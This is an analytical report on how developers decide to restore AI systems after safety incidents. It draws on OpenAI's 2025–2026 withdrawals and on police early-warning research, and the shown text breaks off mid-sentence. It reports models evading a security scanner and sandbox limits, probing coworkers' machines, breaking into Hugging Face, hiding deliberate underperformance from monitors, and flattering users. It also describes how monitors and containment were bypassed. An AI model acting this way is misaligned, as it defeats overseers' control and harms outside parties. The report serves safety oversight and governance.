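# Criteria for returning an AI system to deployment after a safety incident

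## What it means to return an AI system to deployment

Developers and governments sometimes take an AI system out of use because it has caused harm or come close to causing it. Someone must then decide whether the system goes back into service, when, and on what terms. They rarely wait for full information, because customers who rely on the system want it back and the developer loses income while it is off. The investigation may have explained only part of what went wrong, and testing cannot prove that the failure will never happen again. Whoever decides therefore has to judge how likely a repeat is and how much risk to accept.

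In this report, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted in a way that could have caused serious harm. This includes near misses, such as a model breaking out of a closed test environment without damaging anything. Withdrawal means taking a system wholly or partly out of use by pausing it, restricting access or going back to an earlier version. Redeployment means putting a withdrawn system, or a repaired version of it, back into use. A recurrence is a repeat of the same kind of harmful behaviour after redeployment.

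A withdrawn system differs from a model held back before release because it has a history of real use, including at least one known failure, and users who depend on it. As an example of a model held back, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI had decided against releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

### Forms of withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of how a developer can pull back a model that people are already using. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of it from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. They sort the available measures into five groups:

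- Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts access down to an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: the developer caps the number of prompts, users, applications or calls to other software.
- Restrictions on capabilities or features: the developer filters dangerous outputs, shortens the stretch of text the model can work with at once, stops customers from training it further, or limits how far it can act on its own.
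- Restrictions on use: the developer bars the model from high-stakes applications, or cuts it off from tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown: the developer removes the model from the market, powers down the hardware or destroys the model altogether. A moratorium also belongs here, under which the model stays off until an independent review approves its return.

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company brings back a cap on prompts per hour for most customers but exempts emergency services and energy firms. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the same measures as a spectrum. If withdrawal comes in degrees, return does too, so lifting a cap, readmitting a group of users and reconnecting a tool are all redeployment decisions, even if the developer never switched the model off.

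The framework's stated limit is that it works only while the developer controls access. Once a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) are public or stolen, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. An earlier version is also not automatically a safe fallback. In another hypothetical case, a model hijacks other users' requests to get itself more computing power, and its developer keeps the older models off as well until it knows whether they could do the same.

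O'Brien and colleagues offer much less guidance on returning a model to deployment. They want a process for authorising redeployment, with extensive testing that ideally involves outside auditors and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). They want an "extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, but they do not say how high, or which test results would clear it. The closest they come to describing a procedure is a note on the COVID-19 vaccine trials that paused when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to restart, stay stopped or start slowly with more testing, and regulators then reviewed the recommendation. The paper's closing list of open research questions includes the requirements for redeploying a model.

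Official guidance has the same gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives general guidance to organisations that build or use AI. The *Manage* part of the playbook covers what to do after deactivating a system. NIST advises organisations to keep the evidence and look for the root cause, meaning the condition without which the incident would not have happened. They should also "Establish criteria for redeploying updated system components", and permanently retire any component that cannot be updated to meet them. NIST lets each organisation decide the criteria, adding only that they should take trustworthiness into account.

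NIST is more specific about when to switch an AI system off than about when to return it to deployment. One of its conditions for switching a system off is that the risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, which suggests that the system could return once the risk is back within tolerance. But the organisation also has to set that tolerance, so it must still decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST describes the playbook's suggestions as voluntary and plans to update them after it revises the framework.

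### What exactly comes back

An AI system in use includes the model's weights, its safeguards, its permissions and the people who can use it. Safeguards are anything around or inside the model meant to prevent or limit harmful behaviour. A developer can therefore return the system unchanged, retrain the model and return new weights, or keep the old weights and add new safeguards, reduce the model's permissions or offer it to different users. Developers often combine these changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal model, retrained it, added a new monitor and then restored limited access.

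Evidence about one configuration of a model may not hold for another. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and is protected by classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and route them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards.

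That is a good result for Fable 5, but it gives no assurance about Mythos 5, which runs the same weights without that protection. The case for Mythos 5 depends on who uses it, and would fail if Anthropic opened it to everyone. Safeguard test results apply only to the product that has the safeguards, but results from testing the weights can apply to both. For example, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour such as deception in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the weights are the same.

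Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also returned from withdrawal on different terms. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had suspended access to both over national security concerns. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the government first allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and Fable 5 followed worldwide on 1 July.

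O'Brien and colleagues point out that after retraining a model, a developer has to check both that the repair fixed the fault and that it did not introduce new ones. If the developer changes only the safeguards and not the weights, the old tests of the model remain valid, but the fault is still in the model and will reappear if the safeguard fails or someone removes it.

### Four questions and two errors

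Anyone deciding whether to return an AI system to deployment has to settle four things. The first is the highest chance of recurrence they will accept, which has to be lower the more harm a recurrence would do compared with a longer wait. The second is which tests can show whether the system meets that threshold. The third is how to monitor the system after its return, when real use will produce situations that no test included, and under what conditions to withdraw it again. The fourth is who has the authority to approve or refuse the return.

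It is a mistake to return a system that is still dangerous or to keep a safe one out of deployment. Returning a dangerous system risks another incident, which could be anything from an embarrassment to a catastrophe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the system. Keeping a safe system out of deployment can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths or serious economic harm. People also lose the system's benefits. For example, Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

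These costs grow as people come to depend on a system. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that few applications depended on either model by then, and worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models that many applications rely on. The same pressure affects decisions about returning a model to deployment. Service contracts may promise customers a minimum uptime, and the paper advises developers to include exceptions so that a contract does not pressure them to redeploy a dangerous model.

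A recurrence is also easier to see than the harm from keeping a safe system off. It has a date and often victims, while the harm from keeping the system off is mostly work that never got done. A regulator who expects blame for a recurrence will probably favour delay, while a developer losing customers to a competitor will probably favour an earlier return.

The same trade-off applies to each request after a system returns. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks a particular technique described in a report from Amazon. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Making a filter stricter catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, while a better filter can reduce one error without adding much to the other. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice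 from experts and retrained it, so that it stopped far fewer harmless requests and still generally caught the harmful ones. Improving a classifier may therefore be more useful than debating how strict to make it.

How far to trust a test depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is how common the fault is among all the systems being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has 1,000 repaired systems to judge and 20 of them still have the fault, a base rate of 2%. The test catches 90% of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, so it flags 18 faulty systems and 98 sound ones (false positives). The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged systems that are faulty, is therefore only 18 out of 116, or about 16%.

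If 500 of the 1,000 systems still carry the fault, the same test flags 450 faulty systems and 50 sound ones, and its positive predictive value rises to 90%. But a pass is then much weaker evidence that a system is sound. Of the 500 systems that pass, 50 are faulty, compared with 2 of 884 at the lower base rate.

Redeployment is probably closer to the case where the base rate of faults is high, because a system that has already failed will fail again unless the repair worked, and nobody yet knows whether it did. The share of faulty systems among those that pass the test therefore matters more to a decision about return than the share among those it flags.

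### Why police evidence helps, and where it stops helping

AI systems have returned from withdrawal too few times to support any statistics on recurrence. Police departments have far more experience with a similar decision. They give people weapons and authority, some of them do harm, and supervisors have to decide who can keep working and under what conditions. Many departments use an early-intervention system (also called an early-warning system), a database that flags officers whose records suggest future misconduct so that supervisors can act. Departments also order fitness-for-duty evaluations, which are psychological or medical examinations to decide whether an employee can safely do the job. Researchers have studied both, including how they fail, so police work is a useful source of evidence on how well a bad record predicts the next offence and how far to trust an examination that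 the employer arranges.

The comparison breaks down in several places, though, and not always in the same direction.

A developer can copy a model, rebuild the situation in which it failed, and run it many times to measure how often it fails again. A police department cannot repeat a traffic stop this way, so it has to infer from an officer's personnel file some of what a developer can measure. However, OpenAI notes that a replayed model will not always repeat its misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because the rebuilt environment never exactly matches the original. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, as an officer may in front of a psychologist.

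Unlike one officer's failing, a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy. An officer who failed once in a million encounters would very likely retire without an incident, but a model that failed once in a million requests and answered 50 million a day would fail about 50 times a day. An attacker who discovers how to trigger the flaw in one copy can also use the method on the others. Recurrence rates per officer therefore cannot serve as thresholds for a model, even if researchers have measured them carefully.

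Retraining an AI system also differs from retraining an officer. An officer is still the same person after a training course, so the old record still helps predict what that person will do. A developer can alter a model's weights directly, which may remove the fault at its source. But the more the retraining changes the model, the less its earlier record applies, including its long periods of good behavior.

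Finally, an officer has employment rights. Depending on the law and the contract, a department may need grounds to order an examination, and may have to keep medical details private and defend a dismissal on appeal. A model has no such rights, so its developer can test it without limit, keep it off on suspicion alone or delete it. This makes caution easier, because mistakenly keeping a model out of service harms users and the developer but wrongs no employee. It does not guard against leniency, however. An officer can challenge an overly harsh evaluation, but when a developer tests its own model and wants it back in service, there may be nobody to challenge an overly generous one.

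## How developers have restored AI systems they withdrew

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update and an internal research model and paused large parts of its research and training work. Each time, it decided for itself when to resume. Most of what outsiders know about restoring AI systems comes from the accounts OpenAI published afterwards.

### The long-running model

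OpenAI published the fullest account on 20 July 2026. It concerns a model built to work on one problem for very long periods without supervision. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI staff had limited, monitored access to the model when it began to behave in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not detected.

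Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs. This model often kept trying. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around the sandbox's restrictions to do so. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model deliberately evaded the scanner and said so in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

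OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, and the contest arguably benefited, but pausing the model could not undo the publication.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial evaluations, and reports that improving on these led to safer behaviour in real use. Its models had been getting worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so it trained the model to remember them, and the model then followed its instructions for longer. It added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI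 also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by rebuilding "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

That result is stronger evidence about the monitor than about the model. The model still took misaligned actions in the replays, and OpenAI gives no figure showing whether the retraining had made them rarer. The case for restoring access therefore rested largely on the monitor catching those actions.

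OpenAI gives three examples of actions that the safeguards missed. In the first, the model opened a session with fewer restrictions than its task required. In the second, after finding that a resource had disappeared, it explored other machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, when its commands kept hanging, it ran one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. That command did no damage only because it timed out, and the attempt to enter colleagues' machines looks much like the behaviour that led OpenAI to pause the model. The "low severity" rating may still be fair, since none of these actions could have had far-reaching effects. But another reviewer might have rated them differently, and OpenAI does not say who did the rating or on what scale.

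OpenAI also leaves out most of what a reader would need to check its conclusion, including the number of environments, the number of replays in each, and the share of misaligned actions caught before and after the repair. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 10% to 40%, with the safeguards still missing 60 of every 100 misaligned actions, or a rise from 50% to 95%, with them missing only 5.

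OpenAI also does not mention a pass mark set in advance. Without one, the people who want the model back can decide that any result is good enough. OpenAI reports no outside check of the replays and does not say whether it set some failures aside while building the monitor. A monitor designed around particular failures will probably do well on those but may do worse on new ones.

OpenAI restored access for limited internal use only. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many sessions the model ran in those weeks or before the pause, and the count might not include circumventions that the monitor missed. OpenAI had deliberately made the safeguards cautious at first, then kept adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions. It says this did not weaken them. However, each adjustment moved the system a little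 further from the version that went through the replays, and OpenAI does not mention repeating them.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

News of a far more serious incident broke in the same week. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI models had left their closed environment during internal testing, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not directed them to do this and did not know about it for several days.

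In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. In July, OpenAI resumed evaluations after a repair, before it understood the wider cause, and the behaviour returned within days.

OpenAI's understanding of that cause changed over the following weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue because the models had compromised another company's platform. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses several contributing factors, including difficult tasks that gave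 the models no safe way out and gaps in the safeguards' coverage of internal evaluations.

The diagnosis determines what counts as a repair. Closing a hole in the sandbox is enough if the hole was the root cause. But if the cause is that models under pressure to finish a hard task will look for any way to do it, closing one hole leaves that tendency in place, and the next model may find another hole.

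The incident also showed that a decision to restore access can be narrow. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work, internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. So OpenAI could closely monitor a model working on a task from an employee while other models ran with less oversight elsewhere in the company.

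Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how work resumed. The company fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. It then reviewed its workloads (training runs, evaluations and experiments) one at a time to decide whether each could safely restart. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

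The new controls mostly applied to the model's environment. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. It arranged its networks so that breaking into one part should not be enough to reach the internet, cut back standing access rights, and began testing these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. The strictest requirements applied to work involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities, and to all other cybersecurity work. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still off, waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

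This procedure had an advantage over the earlier replays because reviewers could check each workload against a definite requirement, such as network isolation. It also let useful work resume without waiting for the riskiest workloads. Resuming safety research first makes sense because it produces some of the evidence needed to judge the workloads that follow. However, these requirements did not change the model itself.

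OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after that while it trained and tested smaller models to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI set out when it would stop again. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and says the new security standards have brought great cost and delay to its research.

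Anthropic, by contrast, believed its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents, and that neither company was stopping development.

### Astra and its successor

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 7 August 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. This policy sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and increased its testing of the model.

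OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra. The slowdown had lasted 27 days from the first public warning. By the end of it, OpenAI was more certain that the model was dangerous, but had also improved the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

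The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI had also run Astra on an evaluation inspired by the Hugging Face incident. The model carried out unauthorised activity against targets in 0% of cases, compared with about 48% for Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This is better evidence than the July replays because it measures how often the model misbehaves and compares that rate with a known bad result. The strength of the 0% result depends on how many cases were tested, since a model that fails once in 200 attempts will usually get through 50 without failing.

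With the same release, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. In tests that mostly involved explicit instructions to evade oversight, Astra sometimes escaped monitors and hid that it was deliberately underperforming. Few users would give such instructions, so the tests may not reflect ordinary behaviour. Still, a clean result from Astra deserves somewhat less trust than the same result from a model whose reasoning is easier to follow.

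OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because, as CBS News quoted the company, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". By November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that releases a successor doesn't have to show that it has repaired the faulty version. But the successor may share much of that version's training and have the same fault, so the developer still has to test for it.

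### The September pause and the October restart

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reported on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access.

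In September, weeks after OpenAI had begun isolating its riskier research from the internet, a model in a research environment got online again. This looks broadly like a recurrence, but it does not prove that the finished controls failed. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to put them in place, so the incident may have happened in a part of the system it had not yet upgraded.

Before this restart, OpenAI ran a more demanding test than a replay, which can only show whether a known failure happens again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before training resumed. Agents can also miss flaws, and BNN Bloomberg's report does not say whether OpenAI sent them in again after the fixes, or how long they would have had to search without success before the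 company called the environment safe.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time, so everyone using the published version still had the flaw. The same can happen with an AI system if its developer repairs one copy and keeps running others.

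Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

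Their review shows the value of an outside check, since it found weaknesses in the monitoring that OpenAI relied on for its decisions. But it did not confirm that the faults had been repaired, which is what a decision to restart needs most, and the public has only OpenAI's own statements as evidence that they were.

### How warnings and release rules changed after GPT-4o

The oldest case involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

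In a post-mortem the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained why it had released the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

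The user trial was a particularly poor guide because users tended to enjoy the model's sycophancy. The update had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of a model that agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that this change had weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Asking users whether they liked the result then repeated the mistake of relying on their approval.

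OpenAI could easily return to the earlier version because it already had a record with the same users. The company did not need to prove that a repair worked before restoring normal service, and it gave up only whatever the update had improved. Reverting was not an option for the long-running model, because the persistence that caused the trouble also made the model useful.

OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build evaluations for sycophancy and let some users volunteer to try updates early. The commitment on qualitative evidence would have changed the outcome in April 2025, but it still left OpenAI to decide whose concerns counted and how much concern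 was enough to block a launch.

### OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

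The guidelines are about training, but because they cover continuing a run as well as starting one, they also apply to restarting after a pause. 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, sets out what the documentation should cover:

- Training: developers should review their data and grading so that a model cannot earn high scores by cheating. They should also track whether it recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response, which researchers call evaluation awareness.
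- Containment: developers should secure both the sandbox and the systems that host it, attack them continuously to find flaws, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.
- Monitoring: the system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

Once the documentation is ready, someone other than its author checks the argument for flaws, independently estimates the risk, and presents the findings in an objections report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance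 reviews. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs.

These rules would have given the GPT-4o testers' concerns more weight. An objections report puts doubts in writing and requires the team to answer them, and a veto lets one unconvinced reviewer stop a run. The automatic pause also addresses part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI saw warning signs and let the evaluation continue. It would not help if someone acknowledged the alert and continued anyway.

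Bu reports that, under the guidelines, investigators of a serious incident should look for its root cause by experiment. One method is ablation, removing one ingredient of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. Another is resampling, running the model repeatedly from the same point to see what it does. During the investigation, staff would get regular updates and could apply to see the original records. Afterwards, OpenAI would publish its findings and the changes it had made. It would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

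Experiments like these could have helped in July, when OpenAI resumed evaluations before it understood the cause. If removing a suspected cause stops the behaviour and reintroducing that cause brings the behaviour back, a developer has much better grounds for believing that it has fixed the right thing. As Bu describes them, the guidelines do not require developers to finish an investigation before restarting. 杨 (Yang, 2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, mentions a related requirement that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove the effects of its output. Otherwise, a company that trains new models on material from older ones could withdraw a faulty model while its influence remains in later models.

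One remaining weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company and reports to people who want the run to go ahead. Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, could see the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it, but Bu's account gives neither a veto. The other is that the account sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so a veto would depend on each leader's own sense of what is safe enough.

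OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and that they would probably change. They could have been tested three days after publication, when OpenAI resumed training its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's report on the restart describes the security tests and fixes but does not mention a safety case, an objections report or a review by senior leaders.

### Comparing the cases

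The table covers the cases in which OpenAI took a model, or work on one, out of use and later resumed.

| Case | Why OpenAI acted | What it changed | Evidence before return | What came back first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophantic answers | Went back to the previous version | The previous version's record in use | The previous version, for all users | New rules for releases |
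| Long-running model, 2026 | Evasion of restrictions during internal use | Retraining, new evaluations, whole-session monitor | Replay of a small set of past failures | Limited internal access | No serious circumvention seen in several weeks |
| Research workloads, July–August 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | A separate decision on each workload | A restricted way to execute code | Another model reached the internet in September |
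| Astra, August–September 2026 | Possible critical hacking ability | Stricter security, stronger protections against misuse | Capability and safety evaluations | Internal work that met the strictest requirements | Public release on 3 September |
| Frontier training, September–October 2026 | A research model's limited access to the internet | Tighter security, no internet access | Attempted breakouts by AI agents | Training, on 1 October | OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October |

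All five cases come from OpenAI, which probably reflects what the company has chosen to publish more than how its models compare with others. The best-known withdrawal elsewhere, that of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was the US government's decision. Because developers can pause and restore a model without announcing it, the total number of restarts is unknown, and nobody can calculate what share of them were followed by a recurrence.

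OpenAI has also been the main judge of its own results. It told Fortune (2026) that its review of the Hugging Face incident involved outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, and METR and Redwood published their own investigation. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' written reasoning. Without those quotations, readers had to accept OpenAI's interpretation of the models' behaviour. In September the company introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports with it. The framework should make more information public, but it is voluntary.

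Even OpenAI may not have had the full record when it made these decisions. By late October, its review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. A developer that is still discovering old incidents cannot know how often its models failed before a repair, so it cannot reliably judge whether they fail less often now.

OpenAI changed the long-running model's training, monitoring and user controls together, so if the model did behave better afterwards, it is impossible to tell which changes helped. The follow-up was also too short to show whether the repairs worked, because a few weeks without incident could simply mean that the circumstances that set off the problem had not recurred.

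The failures are more informative than the successes because one counterexample disproves a general rule. GPT-4o passed its evaluations and pleased its test users, so those results are not sufficient grounds for releasing a model. In July 2026 the behaviour came back despite a repair, so a developer that fixes the visible fault cannot assume it has fixed the cause.

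## Can police early-warning systems pick out the officers who will offend?

A developer deciding whether to redeploy a model wants to know which signs in its record point to another failure, and police departments want to know the same about their officers. US departments have run early-intervention systems since the 1980s, and researchers have compared the systems' flags with what the officers did next. In the better systems, flagged officers are riskier than their colleagues. But most flagged officers have no recorded misconduct over the following year or two, and the systems miss many of the officers who do.

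### From record to intervention

*Police Early Intervention Systems* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018) found that the systems generally have four parts: indicators of performance, a procedure for selecting officers, an intervention, and monitoring afterwards. The indicators come mostly from records that departments already keep. *Early Intervention Systems* (2021), an assessment of the evidence from the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, lists the most common indicators, including uses of force, shootings, complaints from the public, lawsuits, disciplinary action, and vehicle chases and crashes.

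Most departments flag an officer who reaches a set number of events in a set period. In a national survey from 1998–99, the most common threshold was three complaints or three use-of-force reports in 12 months. Denver also set thresholds for shorter periods, such as three complaints or uses of force in a quarter. A few departments adjust for the kind of work an officer does by dividing uses of force by arrests or comparing officers in similar posts.

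After a system flags an officer, a supervisor or a committee usually decides whether the flag calls for action. The New York City Police Department's *Early Intervention Program 2025 Annual Public Progress Report* describes the department's process, which has 12 thresholds for flagging officers. They include three complaints to the city's civilian review board in 12 months, a single allegation of racial profiling, a judge's finding that an officer's testimony was not credible, and three cases in a year that prosecutors declined to pursue.

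Once an officer crosses a threshold, staff review the officer's whole career, including past assignments, complaints and body-camera footage. The officer's commander recommends what to do, and a committee of senior officials decides. The committee can order retraining, mentoring, a change of assignment or closer checks of the officer's body-camera video, or take no action. Commanders have 30 business days to document that they have carried out an order, according to the NYPD's report for 2021.

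The programme is separate from discipline, so the department can respond to a complaint before anyone has established whether it is true. In its first report, the NYPD noted that most complaints were still pending when the committee reviewed the officer. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at an officer, but is not in itself proof of misconduct.

### Thresholds and risk scores

A fixed threshold is inexpensive and easy to explain. Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, describe its drawbacks in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, where they worked with the police department to replace it. The department applied the same limits to officers on the midnight shift in a high-crime area as to officers in the business district in the morning. Officers who knew the limits could stay under them by avoiding necessary action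 or not reporting what they had done. Because the system either flagged an officer or did not, supervisors could not see who needed attention most.

The alternative is a statistical model that learns from past records which combinations of events tended to come before misconduct, and gives each officer a risk score. The department can then rank its officers by score and flag only as many as it has the staff to help.

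### Why most flags are false

Proven misconduct is rare, which limits how accurate any system can be. If 30 of a department's 1,000 officers will offend, a system that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 18 correct flags and 97 false ones, and misses 12 offenders. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about 16%. Halving the false-flag rate to 5% would raise that share only to about 27%. For half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 2% of non-offending officers.

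Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the department does after a flag. It may be fine if the officer only has to talk through a recent incident with a supervisor. But a department that suspended everyone it flagged would lose 97 good officers to stop 18 offenders. Worden and colleagues add that false flags can stigmatise good officers, and that fellow officers may then stop trusting the system.

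Carton and colleagues used 432 features of officers' records and the areas they patrolled to predict who would have an "adverse event" within a year. They trained the model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. In their comparison, the old thresholds for flagging officers picked out 667 of 1,509, and 43 of those had an adverse event. That is 6% of the flagged officers, against 5.5% of all officers, so the thresholds did little better than random selection. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) found that thresholds also predicted poorly in Phoenix.

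Charlotte's new model found slightly more of the officers at risk than the old system and raised far fewer false flags, but only 48 of its 475 flags (10%) were correct. Carton and colleagues counted preventable vehicle accidents and injuries as adverse events, along with unjustified force and upheld complaints, so their figures do not show how well the model finds officers who abuse the public.

The largest of these studies, *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre that helped Chicago's police build an early-intervention system. It uses 113,768 yearly records, one for each officer active in each year from 2010 to 2018. For each record, the researchers used up to five years of the officer's history to estimate the chance of misconduct in the next two years. They scored each officer only with models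 trained on other officers, so a good result could not come from memorising that officer's history.

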